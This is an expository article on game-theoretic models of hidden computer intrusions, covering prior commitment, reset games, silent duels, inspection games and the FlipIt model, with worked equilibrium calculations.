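# Prior commitment in games where the defender cannot see the attacker's intrusion

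## Why hidden intrusions lead to strategies chosen in advance

A hidden intrusion is a compromise of a computer system that the owner does not notice when it happens. An attacker copies a cryptographic key, guesses a password or plants software on a server, and the system keeps working as before. The owner, called the defender in security models, can reliably regain control only by resetting the system, which means issuing a new key, changing the password or reinstalling the machine from a clean copy. The defender can do this without knowing whether anyone has broken in, but every reset uses resources. The defender therefore has to decide when to reset without any sign of whether a reset is needed.

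Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can be used to analyze this contest. Its models of hidden intrusion often assume prior commitment, meaning that each player fixes a strategy before knowing anything about what the other does. Much of the recent work responds to advanced persistent threats, which are well-funded attackers who work slowly and quietly toward a specific goal. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models an attacker of this kind who repeatedly takes over a system, learns all its secrets and escapes immediate detection. *Flip the Cloud* (Pawlick, Farhang and Zhu, 2015) considers devices, such as unmanned vehicles, that take commands from a cloud server an attacker may have captured. It justifies prior commitment in a single sentence, which says that both players choose their strategies in advance because the attacker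 can compromise the cloud without the defender's knowledge. That inference is sound for the defender, though it takes several steps, but it needs a further premise for the attacker.

### Terms from game theory

In an open textbook on game theory, Bonanno (2015) requires a strategy to be a complete plan, specifying what the player will do in every situation it might face. In one of his examples, two players take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 10, and whoever brings the running total to 100 wins. The first player can always win by opening with 1 and then answering each number n with 11 − n. This is a complete strategy because it has a reply to every number, but a player who cannot hear the opponent's numbers cannot follow it. The defender in a hidden-intrusion game is in much the same position. Game theorists call a strategy mixed if it involves chance.

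An information set is a group of points in the game that look the same to the player whose turn it is. Because the player does not know which of these points it has reached, its strategy must prescribe the same action, or the same probabilities of each action, at all of them.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. In a leader-follower, or Stackelberg, equilibrium, the leader moves first and picks the strategy that is best for it, given that the follower sees this strategy and responds optimally. If the follower is indifferent between several responses, the usual convention is that it chooses the one the leader prefers. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) explain in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that this convention only makes the optimum well defined, because a small change in the leader's strategy can generally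 make the follower prefer that response.

Subgame perfect equilibrium and perfect Bayesian equilibrium refine Nash equilibrium for games that unfold over time. A subgame starts from a single point that the player to move can recognize, contains everything that can follow, and does not split any information set. Strategies are subgame perfect if they form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, which rules out threats that a player would not carry out. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium adds beliefs, which are the probabilities each player assigns to the points in its information set. Each player acts optimally given its beliefs and derives them from the players' strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. Pawlick and colleagues need this concept for the device in their model, which receives a command and has to judge whether it came from a captured cloud. They use plain Nash equilibrium for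 the struggle over the cloud itself.

### From a blind defender to a schedule

Suppose an attacker may or may not break in on each of three nights, and the defender decides each morning whether to reset. With perfect detection, the defender could face two different records of past intrusions on the first morning, four on the second and eight on the third. Each of these 14 situations needs a decision, so there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible plans. Without detection, the defender cannot tell the records apart, so each morning's records merge into one information set. That leaves three decisions and eight possible plans, each a fixed schedule of which mornings to reset. The defender still remembers its own resets, but those follow from its plan and reveal nothing about the attacker.

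Such a plan is a schedule of move times, possibly random, that uses no information about the opponent. Van Dijk and colleagues call these strategies non-adaptive and note that a player's moves "can be determined before the game starts", because the player gets no feedback during play.

Whether hidden intrusions lead the defender to schedule its resets in advance depends on what a reset reveals. If each reset showed the defender whether it had just removed an attacker, the defender could adjust the timing of the next one. The assumption that resets reveal nothing suits some assets better than others. *FlipThem*, which extends the FlipIt model to several resources, names passwords and cryptographic keys as the natural cases. A new password works equally well whether or not a thief had the old one, so changing it doesn't reveal a theft. But an administrator who examines a server's disk before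 wiping it may find signs of an intrusion.

The argument also holds when the defender randomizes. The defender could pick its whole schedule of resets at random at the start, or it could decide at random each morning whether to reset, with odds that depend on its earlier resets. Kol and Naor, in *Games For Exchanging Information*, a paper on cryptographic protocols among self-interested players, state that these two ways of randomizing are equivalent in games where nobody forgets what they once knew. Choosing at the start therefore gives the defender exactly the same options as choosing along the way. Waiting would help only if the defender could learn something new in the meantime, which it cannot do in this game.

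Strategies chosen in advance can be treated as simultaneous if the later mover cannot see the earlier move, even when the attacker strikes weeks before the defender resets. *Leakage and Protocol Composition in a Game-Theoretic Perspective* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2018) uses "simultaneous" for choices that the players make independently, whatever their timing. It adds that a sequential game has the same expected payoffs as the simultaneous game if the second player cannot tell the first player's actions apart. An analyst can therefore put both sides' schedules into one table and look for a Nash equilibrium there.

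However, the attacker may be able to see the defender's resets even when the defender cannot see intrusions. An attacker who loses access to a server will often notice. Oakley and Oprea (2019) give a less obvious case, in which an attacker who breaks into an organization with detailed logs may be able to learn when the last key rotation or machine refresh took place. This attacker can still choose its whole strategy in advance, as any player in any game can, but the strategy will contain conditions, such as waiting if the last reset is two days old, so it is no longer a schedule. To reduce both players' strategies to schedules, a model must separately assume that the attacker cannot see resets.

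A defender who cannot see an intrusion is in the situation that Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017) describe in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* when they write that "Nash games are games of prior commitment". They first describe the players as moving at the same time, then correct themselves to say that each settles on a strategy before knowing the other's move. Their diagram shows one player moving after the other, with a dashed line between the two points that the second player cannot tell apart. For a hidden intrusion, these points would be "compromised" and "safe".

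### One attack and one reset

A small example shows how much the defender loses by not seeing the attacker's move. A system is worth 1 to whoever holds it at the end. The attacker decides whether to attack, and the defender then decides whether to reset the system. Attacking subtracts 0.3 from the attacker's payoff, and resetting subtracts 0.4 from the defender's. An attack succeeds unless the defender resets. Each cell of the table lists the defender's payoff first.

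| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | 0.6, −0.3 | 0.6, 0 |
| No reset | 0, 0.7 | 1, 0 |

Suppose first that the defender sees any attack before deciding whether to reset. After an attack, resetting leaves it with 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and doing nothing leaves it with 0, so it resets. If there is no attack, it doesn't reset and keeps 1. The attacker can predict this, and since an attack would cost it 0.3 and win nothing, it doesn't attack. The defender therefore gets 1.

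Now hide the attack. No pair of definite choices is stable any more:

- If the defender is sure to reset, the attacker stays away.
- If the attacker is sure to stay away, the defender stops resetting.
- If the defender is sure not to reset, the attacker attacks.
- If the attacker is sure to attack, the defender resets.

The equilibrium has to be mixed, with each player's probabilities leaving the other indifferent. Let r be the probability that the defender resets. An attack succeeds with probability 1 − r, so the attacker's average payoff is (1 − r) − 0.3 = 0.7 − r if it attacks and 0 if it stays away. It is therefore indifferent at r = 0.7. Let q be the probability that the attacker attacks. The defender gets 0.6 if it resets and 1 − q on average if it doesn't, so it is indifferent at q = 0.4. In equilibrium, the defender's average payoff is 0.6 and the attacker's is 0, although the attacker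 ends up with the system in 0.4 × 0.3 = 12 percent of cases.

Write k_D for the defender's cost of a reset and k_A for the attacker's cost of an attack, both between 0 and 1. The same steps then give r = 1 − k_A and q = k_D, so each player's probability of acting depends on the other's cost. If k_D falls, the attacker attacks less often and the defender resets as often as before. This requires the attacker to know k_D, which is a strong assumption. Korzhyk and colleagues regard this as a general weakness of the Nash model in security. A follower who observes the leader's strategy can respond to it without knowing the leader's payoffs, while a Nash attacker has to deduce the defender's strategy from those payoffs.

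The third version of the game is such a case. The defender announces a reset probability, and the attacker learns and believes it before choosing. If the probability r is below 0.7, the attacker does better by attacking and is certain to do so, which gives the defender 0.6 × r, or less than 0.42. If it is just above 0.7, the attacker does better by staying away. The defender then keeps the system, and only the resets reduce its payoff, to 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.72 or slightly less. Compared with the hidden game, the defender resets just as often and gains 0.12, which is the 12 percent of cases in which it used to lose the system. In symbols, the gain is k_D × k_A. The section on announced reset rates covers whether an announcement helps in the same way when the game runs on without end.

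The example also shows why subgame perfection rules out little once intrusions are hidden. If the cost of a reset rises to 1.2 in the version where the defender sees attacks, the plan "reset if attacked" still supports a Nash equilibrium. The attacker stays away, and the defender keeps 1 and never has to carry out the threat. But after an actual attack, a reset would leave the defender with −0.2 instead of 0, so it would not reset. A subgame begins after the attack, so subgame perfection rules out the empty threat. In the hidden version, the defender cannot make this threat because it cannot tell whether it has been attacked. The branches with and without an attack belong to the same information set, so the only subgame is the whole game and every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules out nothing more, because the defender believes that an attack has occurred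 with probability 0.4, and at that belief a reset and no reset are worth the same.

### Three meanings of commitment

Prior commitment means only that a player chooses without information about the other player. The word "commitment" can also mean that the player cannot go back on its choice, or that the other player knows the choice, but prior commitment implies neither.

Choosing without information is enough to produce the defender's 0.6, and neither player has to commit to a strategy. Both can change their minds until the last moment, but in equilibrium neither has a reason to. The defender also has little reason to stay with its strategy, since it gets 0.6 whatever it does. Kol and Naor find equilibria of this kind unsatisfying in their own field because a slight change in what a player believes can completely change its behavior. They prefer strict equilibria, in which each player has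 only one best response, but the hidden game has none. If the defender came to think that the probability of an attack was 0.39, it would stop resetting altogether.

A binding commitment does not change the result if the attacker doesn't know about it. A defender could hand its coin toss to an automatic script that nobody can override, and tell no one. The attacker would know no more than before and have no reason to behave differently, so the result would again be 0.6.

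An announcement that does not bind the defender is no better. Suppose the defender publishes a reset probability of 0.71 but remains free to ignore it. If the attacker believed the announcement and stayed away, the defender would do best to skip the reset and collect 1. The attacker can foresee this and ignores the announcement, so the players are back in the hidden game. Bonanno notes that non-cooperative game theory, the branch to which all these models belong, covers players who can talk but cannot sign binding contracts. Players can therefore bind themselves only if the rules of the game include that power. Announced commitment assumes such a rule. The defender fixes a strategy and the attacker learns it before choosing, and the 0.72 result depended on both properties.

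The defender gains if the attacker learns the odds of a reset, but loses if the attacker also learns whether a reset will happen. An attacker that knew this would strike exactly when no reset was coming, and the defender would average 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.42, less than the 0.6 it would get by resetting every time. Korzhyk and colleagues stress this difference between committing to a probability distribution and choosing at random which definite action to commit to. Van Dijk and colleagues make the same distinction when they define an attacker with "knowledge of strategy" as one that knows the defender's full plan but not the outcome of the defender's randomness.

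In practice, it can be hard for a defender to determine whether an attacker can observe its mixed strategy before acting, as Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr point out in *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability*. One way to model this uncertainty is to include a probability p that the attacker sees the strategy. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues prove that the resulting game has the Nash equilibria of the original game at p = 0 and the leader-follower equilibria at p = 1. They also prove that if a strategy is optimal for a leader and belongs to some Nash equilibrium, it remains an equilibrium strategy for every p in between. The reset game meets this condition because a reset probability of 0.7 appears in both solutions (assuming that an attacker who sees the strategy and is indifferent chooses what is best for the defender). A defender that can commit to a strategy can therefore reset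 with probability 0.7 without knowing whether the attacker sees it, for an expected payoff of 0.6 + 0.12p.

In other games, a strategy that works as a public commitment does worse when nobody sees it. In a two-by-two example from the same paper, the leader earns 2.5 by publicly giving half its probability to an action that it would never choose in simultaneous play, where it earns only 1. If the follower can't see this commitment, giving probability to that action only lowers the leader's payoff. An older dispute concerns followers who see the leader's choice imperfectly. In 1995 the economist Kyle Bagwell questioned whether commitment to a single action has any value when the observation is noisy. Later work by Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens, among others, found that leaders who commit to mixed strategies keep their advantage.

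### When a player would want to change its plan

If prior commitment does not bind anyone, it matters whether a player would want to abandon its plan partway through. Researchers have posed this question precisely for secret sharing, in which a dealer splits a secret into pieces so that a large enough group of players can reconstruct it and a smaller group learns nothing. The players must then exchange their pieces, and a selfish player may prefer to collect the others' pieces and keep its own. Dani, Movahedi and Saia (2012), in *Scalable Mechanisms for Rational Secret Sharing*, ask whether players must commit to their strategies before the game begins or may switch after some rounds, when they may have learned something new. They describe the ordinary Nash equilibrium as belonging to the setting in which players commit up front.

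Kol and Naor introduced a stronger requirement, everlasting equilibrium, in which following the plan is still a best response after every history that can arise while everyone follows it. This is weaker than subgame perfection, which also covers histories that the plan never produces. According to Kol and Naor, everlasting equilibrium eliminates promises that aren't credible, such as a promise to cooperate in the last round, while subgame perfection also eliminates threats that aren't credible.

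Every exact Nash equilibrium already meets the stronger requirement. Suppose that a history has a 1 percent chance of arising and that a player could gain 0.5 by abandoning its plan there. Changing the plan only at that history would raise its expected value at the start by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The original plan is therefore not a best response, so it is not part of a Nash equilibrium. This reasoning assumes that the player values the rest of the game the same way later as at the start, which needs a closer look when the future is discounted.

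The problem arises with approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than some small amount ε by deviating. If ε is 0.01, the plan just described qualifies, even though a player could gain 0.5 by deviating in the rare history. Kol and Naor found this flaw in earlier protocols that relied on encryption. After some enormous number of rounds the players could break the encryption, so nobody would have a reason to cooperate in the last round before that point, or therefore in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Dani and colleagues report a similar flaw in an earlier protocol of their own, in which a certain bad event had a small but constant probability and players who recognized it would deviate.

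A blind defender is safe from this because no history gives it any information about the attacker. Even a weak alarm removes that protection. Suppose that in the reset game an alarm sounds in 5 percent of attacks and never by mistake, and that both players keep to the old odds. The alarm then sounds with probability 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. A defender that resets only when it hears the alarm gets 0.02 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.612, where the second term covers the 60 percent of cases without an attack. Before play begins, ignoring the alarm lowers the defender's expected payoff by only 0.012, so a modeler might well leave the alarm out. But once the alarm has sounded, the defender knows that it is under attack. A certain reset is then worth 0.6 and the old coin toss only 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so a defender that was free to choose would no longer toss the coin.

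## Silent duels and inspection games

In the late 1940s, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, analyzed hidden moves in duels with silent guns. In the 1960s, work on arms control added inspection games, in which one side breaks a rule in secret and the other decides when to look. Both predate *FlipIt*, a game in which neither player immediately knows when the other has moved. Van Dijk and colleagues nevertheless wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, the game theory literature had not explored this stealthy aspect. A few pages later, they make a narrower claim, that *FlipIt* is unique mostly for its stealth and its play in continuous time, but the silent duel has both.

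### A duel with audible shots

Two players, each with one bullet, walk toward each other. Time runs from 0 to 1, and a shot at time t hits with probability t. A player gets 1 for hitting first and −1 if the opponent hits first. Both get 0 if they hit each other at the same moment or both miss. Each player wants to wait for a better shot, but the opponent may fire in the meantime.

If the players can hear each other's shots, a player who survives a miss waits until time 1 and then hits with certainty. Firing first at time t therefore wins with probability t and loses otherwise, for an average payoff of t − (1 − t) = 2t − 1. If the opponent fires first at time t, the average payoff is 1 − 2t. It is better to let the opponent go first before t = 1/2 and to go first after it, so both players fire at 1/2. *Three Way Duels* (Ha, 2019), a thesis that follows a textbook by Samuel Karlin, confirms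 that this plan never averages less than 0. An opponent who fires at 0.4 gives the player 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and an opponent who waits past 1/2 gives the player 0.

The full plan is to fire at 1/2 unless the opponent has already missed, in which case the player waits until 1. A player who can't hear the opponent's shots can't follow this plan.

### The same duel with silent shots

David Blackwell, who worked on duels at RAND, recalled that solving the audible version took him and his colleagues about a day. "Then I got the idea of making each gun silent," he said in an interview quoted in *David Blackwell and the Theory of Duels*, a 2003 classroom activity sheet. *A Short Solution to the Many-Player Silent Duel with Arbitrary Consolation Prize* (Alpern and Howard, 2017) dates the first extensive research on such games of timing to RAND between 1948 and 1952. RAND's *M. A. Girshick* page lists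 a 1949 memorandum that generalizes the silent duel with one bullet each to arbitrary accuracy. Karlin published the standard solution in 1959.

Silence changes one term in the payoffs, which Yanovskaya, in *Duel*, an encyclopedia entry, sets side by side for the two versions. After a miss, an opponent who heard the shot waits for its best chance, while an opponent who heard nothing fires at the time it had planned anyway. A player who fires at time x against an opponent who plans to fire at time y therefore gets, on average:

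- x − (1 − x)y = x − y + xy if x is earlier than y
- −y + (1 − y)x = x − y − xy if x is later than y
- 0 if they fire together

Firing at 1/2 no longer works. An opponent who fires just before 1/2 wins about half the time and loses only about a quarter of the time, because the player's shot at 1/2 may miss. The opponent therefore averages about 1/4. Any other fixed time y fails in the same way, because an opponent who fires just before it averages nearly y². The firing time has to be random, and Alpern and Howard point out that no single moment can be chosen with positive probability, because the opponent would gain by firing an instant earlier.

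In the solution, each player draws its firing time from the density 1/(4t³) on the interval from 1/3 to 1. The probability that a player has fired by time t in that interval is 9/8 − 1/(8t²).

To check that this is an equilibrium, suppose the opponent uses this density and the player fires at some time x in the interval. The player's payoff is x − y, plus xy if y is later than x and minus xy if y is earlier. Averaging over y takes three integrals of y × 1/(4y³) = 1/(4y²):

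- over the whole interval, (3 − 1)/4 = 1/2, which is the opponent's average firing time
- from x to 1, (1/x − 1)/4
- from 1/3 to x, (3 − 1/x)/4

The expected payoff is therefore

x − 1/2 + x × [(1/x − 1)/4 − (3 − 1/x)/4] = x − 1/2 + x × [1/(2x) − 1] = 0.

The x cancels, so every firing time from 1/3 to 1 is equally good. A shot before 1/3 always comes first and earns x − 1/2 + x/2 = (3x − 1)/2, which is negative. No reply earns more than 0, so neither player can gain by changing its plan.

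The density itself comes from the same condition. Ha starts with an unknown density f on an interval from a to 1 and requires the expected payoff to be 0 at every x. Writing r(x) for x × f(x) and differentiating the condition twice leaves x r′(x) = −2r(x). Its solutions are r(x) = k/x², so f(x) = k/x³. Putting this back into the condition gives

x(1 − k − k/a) + k(3 − 1/a) = 0.

This can hold for every x only if a = 1/3 and k = 1/4.

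The average firing time is 1/2, as in the audible duel, but 5/8 of the shots come before 1/2 and a smaller number come much later. When shots are audible, a player can safely be predictable, because an opponent who fires early and misses faces a certain hit. When shots are silent, an opponent who misses is in much less danger, so the player is protected only by the opponent not knowing when to fire.

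Two variants show that a hidden move does not always require a random plan. In the activity sheet, players can fire only at whole seconds from 1 to 6, and the hit probability rises by one sixth each second. Both can then fire at 3 seconds, even with silent guns. Firing at 2 seconds, the nearest earlier moment, hits with probability 1/3 and gives an expected payoff of 1/3 − 2/3 × 1/2 = 0. With steps shorter than a sixth of the duel, firing one step early is again an advantage. Ha considers players who can't fire before some time b. If b is at most 1/3, the solution does not change. If b is above 1/2, both fire as soon as they can. For values in between, they mix the two plans. With b = 0.4, each fires immediately with probability 0.625 and otherwise at a random time between 0.5 and 1.

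Players begin to fire earlier when they have more competitors. In Alpern and Howard's model, n players shoot at separate targets. The earliest hit wins the prize, which is split equally if all miss. The players begin to fire at t = 1/(n + 1), which is 1/3 for two players and 1/7 for six. Kun (2018), in *Silent Duels and an Old Paper of Restrepo*, traces the general solution for several bullets to a paper by Rodrigo Restrepo. Kun had found that textbooks either stated only that optimal strategies exist or covered just one or two bullets.

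*The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988) defines a silent game of timing as one in which each player must commit at the outset to a time for its move, independently of what the other does. This is prior commitment, and it needs no enforcement. In a silent duel, a player still alive at time 0.6 has learned that the opponent either missed or hasn't fired, but this is no reason to change the plan. Any shots the opponent fired before 0.6 affect all the player's remaining firing times equally, so those times are still equally good.

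A silent duel differs from a hidden intrusion in that only the misses stay hidden, since a hit ends the duel and both players know about it. An intruder wants the successful move to stay hidden, as it does in an inspection game.

### One inspection in two periods

Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, studied an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as seismic events under a nuclear test ban. The other player, the inspectee, wants to break the agreement without getting caught. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes this early work as a game in which one player wants to violate a treaty secretly while the other plans its inspections.

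The game has n periods and m inspections, with m smaller than n. The inspectee violates at most once and sees each inspection as it takes place. The inspector discovers a violation only by inspecting in the same period, which ends the game. Suppose the inspector gets 1 for catching a violation, −1 if one goes undetected and 0 if there is none, and the inspectee gets the opposite. Write v(n, m) for the inspector's expected payoff in equilibrium. The first period then looks like this:

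| | Inspectee obeys | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | v(n − 1, m − 1) | 1 |
| Don't inspect | v(n − 1, m) | −1 |

The table defines each game in terms of shorter ones. The recursion ends when the inspector has enough inspections for every remaining period, where v = 0, or has none left, where v = −1 because the inspectee can violate safely.

With one inspection in two periods, the entries under "obeys" are v(1, 0) = −1 and v(1, 1) = 0. Let p be the probability that the inspector inspects in the first period. The inspector's average payoff is −p if the inspectee obeys in that period and p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 if the inspectee violates. These are equal at p = 1/3. By the same calculation, the inspectee violates in the first period with probability 1/3, and the value of the game is −1/3. The inspector saves its inspection for the second period with probability 2/3, because after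 an early inspection the inspectee knows that the second period is safe.

The next game, with one inspection in three periods, uses this result. The entries under "obeys" become v(2, 0) = −1 and v(2, 1) = −1/3, so p = 1/4 and the value is −1/2.

### Why undetected violations need not matter

The recursion has a gap. After a period without an inspection, the game continues in one of two ways, depending on whether the inspectee has just violated. The table treats these as two separate games, as if the inspector knew which one it was in. This is harmless if the inspectee can violate only once. After an undetected violation nothing remains to be caught, so the inspector loses nothing by acting as if the violation were still to come.

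*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) works out when the inspector's ignorance doesn't matter in a game with several possible violations. The inspectee may violate up to k times, at most once per period, and each success may bring a different reward. For example, a thief may steal nuclear material in stages and gain most from the theft that completes a bomb. An inspection always catches a violation made in the same period, and the game then ends. The inspectee keeps its earlier rewards but incurs a penalty, which is a fixed multiple b of the reward that the caught violation would have brought.

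Under these assumptions, the probability of an inspection depends only on b and on the numbers of periods and inspections left. With one inspection and n periods, it is 1/(n + b). With m inspections and b = 0, meaning that getting caught ends the game without a further penalty, it is m/n, and every set of m periods is equally likely to be inspected. In the game with three periods, one inspection and b = 1, allowing a second violation with the same reward lowers the inspector's value from −1/2 to −3/4, but the inspector still inspects in the first period with probability 1/4.

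Von Stengel also proves a converse. If the inspectee's payoff depends only on its number of successes and on whether it is caught, the inspector's strategy is independent of past violations only if the penalty is proportional to the reward. Suppose instead that each success brings 1 and that an inspectee who is caught pays a fine of 1 and returns its earlier gains. The penalty is then 1 at the first violation and 2 at the second. If there are three periods and one inspection, and the inspector doesn't use it in the first period, it should inspect in the second with probability 1/(2 + penalty/reward). This is 1/3 if the inspectee has obeyed so far and 1/4 if it has violated once. The inspector doesn't know which applies, so it can't follow the strategy given by the recursion.

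When the penalty is proportional, the two probabilities are equal, and the inspector can use the recursive solution without knowing which violations it missed. The realistic game has information sets that group different histories of undetected violations. Von Stengel splits these sets to get a game with full information, solves that game by recursion, and finds that the inspector behaves identically in all the pieces of a set. The same strategy therefore works in the realistic game, with the same equilibrium payoffs. With 10 inspections in 20 periods, the inspector can choose among 184,756 sets of dates, but the recursion only has to track how many periods, inspections and violations remain.

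For two periods the reason is easy to see, because the inspector's probability has to balance the inspectee's reward against its penalty, and only their ratio matters. For longer games, von Stengel reports finding no intuitive explanation and regards the algebraic proof as the best explanation available.

The inspector can follow a schedule set in advance, because the only thing it can learn during the game is that it has caught a violation, and by then it has no decisions left to make.

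The probability of inspecting depends heavily on what happens after a violation is caught. *On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, describes a company that must get rid of a truckload of toxic waste every day. It can do so legally at a cost q, or dump the waste in the river and pay 1 if an inspector is watching. Getting caught doesn't end the game. As long as the inspector has some inspections left, but fewer than the remaining days, it should inspect each day with probability q. Dumping then costs q on average, the same as legal disposal. With q = 1/2 and a single inspection for 20 days, the inspector uses it on the first day with probability 1/2. In von Stengel's game with b = 0, that probability would be 1/20.

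### Announcing the inspection schedule

In the games above, one side's loss is the other's gain. Michael Maschler argued in the 1960s that this does not suit arms control, where a caught violation is bad for the inspector too, because it means the inspection regime has failed. He also let the inspector announce its probabilities and bind itself to them, which is called inspector leadership. The inspectee can't do the same, since it can hardly declare that it will break the agreement. Von Stengel extends Maschler's result to several violations and describes the commitment as a roulette wheel that determines in each period whether the inspector inspects. The inspectee can verify the wheel's odds but has to act before it sees the result.

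Take one inspection in two periods again. An undetected violation gives the inspectee 1 and the inspector −1, as before, but a caught one now gives the inspectee −1 and the inspector −1/2. The first period looks like this, with the inspector's payoff first:

| | Inspectee obeys | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | −1, 1 | −1/2, −1 |
| Don't inspect | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

Without an announcement, the inspector again inspects in the first period with probability 1/3, because that leaves the inspectee indifferent. The inspectee violates in that period with probability 2/3, and the average payoffs are −2/3 for the inspector and 1/3 for the inspectee.

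If the inspector publicly commits to the same probability of 1/3, the inspectee is still indifferent and, by the usual convention, obeys in the first period. One time in three, the inspector uses up the inspection in the first period, and the inspectee violates safely in the second. Otherwise the inspection remains for the second period, and the inspectee obeys in both. The inspector's average payoff is therefore −1/3, half the previous loss, and the inspectee still gets 1/3.

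Von Stengel proves that this pattern holds in general. The inspector announces the probabilities it would have used anyway, and the inspectee obeys for as long as any inspections remain, then violates as often as it can. The inspector never catches anyone. It gains because the announcement prevents violations it would otherwise have caught, and catching them would have hurt both sides. In the example, the announcement cuts the loss by half, but with the same payoffs and one inspection in 20 periods, it cuts the loss by only about 7 percent. In the zero-sum version, announcing the probabilities makes no difference, because at p = 1/3 the inspector gets −1/3 whatever the inspectee does.

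As in the one-shot reset game, the announcement must be binding, and it changes how the other side responds but not the probabilities.

### Violations that last until someone looks

Dresher's inspector either catches a violation in the act or misses it for good. By contrast, a thief can use a stolen password until the owner changes it, so the damage grows with time. Models in which damage grows until someone acts also predate *FlipIt*. *Imperfect Inspection Games* describes work by Derman on a machine that fails at an unknown time and stays broken until someone inspects it. Both inspections and downtime cost money, so the owner looks for the cheapest inspection schedule. Diamond then replaced the machine with an operator who acts strategically. Ferguson and Melolidakis cite a 1982 paper by Diamond on "unobservable inspections".

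A simple game of this type has a solution much like that of the silent duel. A violator starts a violation at some time s between 0 and 1, and an inspector inspects once, at a time t that the violator can't observe. The inspection ends any violation under way, and a final check at time 1 ends any that starts later. The violator's payoff is the time the violation goes undetected, and the inspector loses the same amount. If the inspector always inspected at time 1/2, the violator could start just afterwards and gain almost 1/2.

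Suppose the inspector draws t from a density f instead. If the violator waits a short time δ longer before starting, it loses δ of undetected time, but with probability f(s) × δ the inspection falls in that gap and the violator gains about 1 − s. The two effects balance if f(s) = 1/(1 − s), and this density integrates to 1 on the interval from 0 to 1 − 1/e (about 0.63). The violator then gets 1/e (about 0.37) on average whenever it starts in that interval, and less if it starts later. In equilibrium, the violator starts immediately with probability 1/e and has started by time s with probability 1/(e(1 − s)), which reaches 1 at s = 1 − 1/e.

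In this game, time is continuous, neither player sees the other move, and the successful violation is hidden, all features that van Dijk and colleagues considered new. The game ends once the inspector finds the violation, whereas a reset in *FlipIt* only returns control to the defender, and the attacker can take it back at any time.

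## FlipIt: two players who never see each other move

Unlike silent duels and inspection games, *FlipIt* never ends. Three of the game's four designers worked at RSA Laboratories, the research arm of a security company. According to *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015), the designers proposed the game in response to an advanced persistent threat against RSA. Van Dijk and colleagues write that the attackers reportedly aimed to steal military secrets or intellectual property from organizations that relied on RSA's authentication tokens.

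### One resource and a cost for every move

Two players compete for one resource, such as a password, a key or a server. The game runs in continuous time and has no end. Either player can move at any moment, and whoever moved last controls the resource. The defender's move is a reset and the attacker's is an intrusion, and both always succeed immediately. Moving while already in control changes nothing except to lower that player's payoff. The defender starts in control. If both players move at the same instant, the moves cancel out.

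What counts as a move depends on the scale of the model. If the resource is one account, the attacker moves by learning the password and the defender by changing it. Van Dijk and colleagues also apply the game to whole organizations, where the attacker moves by carrying out a campaign that captures the essential systems, and the defender by replacing every password and reinstalling every critical server across the company.

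A player's benefit is the share of time it controls the resource minus the average cost of its moves per unit of time. A defender that holds a server 70 percent of the time and resets it every 10 days at a cost of 2 has a benefit of 0.7 − 2/10 = 0.5. The unit of cost is a day of control, so a reset with a cost of 2 cancels out two days of holding the server. Merlevede, Grossklags and colleagues (2019), in *Exponential Discounting in Security Games of Timing*, point out that if two players spend the same amount on a move but one values control twice as highly, that player's cost in these units is half as large.

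The benefit is an average over unlimited time, so no single day affects it. The defender's head start therefore adds nothing, and if a player moved only once, the cost of that move would average out to zero.

Van Dijk and colleagues explain that *FlipIt*, though a long contest, is not a repeated game in the usual sense, where both players act in every round and each round starts afresh. *FlipIt*'s players choose when to act, and who has control is hidden and carries over from one moment to the next.

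### What a move reveals

Van Dijk and colleagues first describe the game with a button and a light. Pressing the button takes control, and the light flashes if the opponent had control until then. *BG-FlipIn* (Jiao, Chen and Hong, 2025), which adds an insider to the game, has a similar rule, under which a player can't tell who has control without moving. The standard version in the formal analysis has no light, so a move reveals nothing, as when a defender changes a password.

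In other versions, a player learns more each time it moves, either when the opponent last moved or the full history of both players' moves. Before play begins, a player may also know the opponent's average rate of moves or entire strategy, except for the outcome of any random draws.

If the opponent draws each waiting time independently of the earlier ones, knowing its last move is as useful as knowing the full history, because the timing of its next move depends only on when it last moved. Knowing the opponent's rate or strategy in advance helps only a player who gets no feedback during the game. A player with feedback can estimate both during play, and because the game never ends, the time this takes doesn't affect its average payoff.

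In this framework, a strategy is a rule for how long to wait before the next move. The rule can use everything the player has seen, which means the times of its own moves and whatever each of them revealed. If moves reveal nothing, the rule can use only the times of the player's own earlier moves. It sets the first waiting time before any move, and each later one from the moves already set. The player can therefore settle all its moves before the game starts, including any random ones, as with the three-morning schedule in the first section. So Merlevede and colleagues treat a strategy as a probability distribution over sets of move times.

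This conclusion changes only if information arrives during play, because the second waiting time may then depend on something nobody knows at the start. The player can take earlier information into account when drawing up the schedule.

### How two periodic schedules share the time

In a periodic schedule, moves are evenly spaced in time, and the player makes the first one at a random time within one interval. Each player chooses only a rate, f_D for the defender and f_A for the attacker.

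Suppose the defender resets at least as often as the attacker attacks. Each interval between resets has length 1/f_D and begins with the defender in control. Attacks are at least as far apart as resets, so at most one falls in each interval, and the probability that one does equals the average number of attacks per interval, f_A/f_D. An attack is equally likely at every point in the interval and gives the attacker control until the next reset, which is half an interval away on average. The attacker therefore controls the resource for a share f_A/(2f_D) of the time.

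If the defender resets every 3 days and the attacker attacks every 4.5 days, two out of three intervals between resets contain an attack, and the attacker has control one third of the time.

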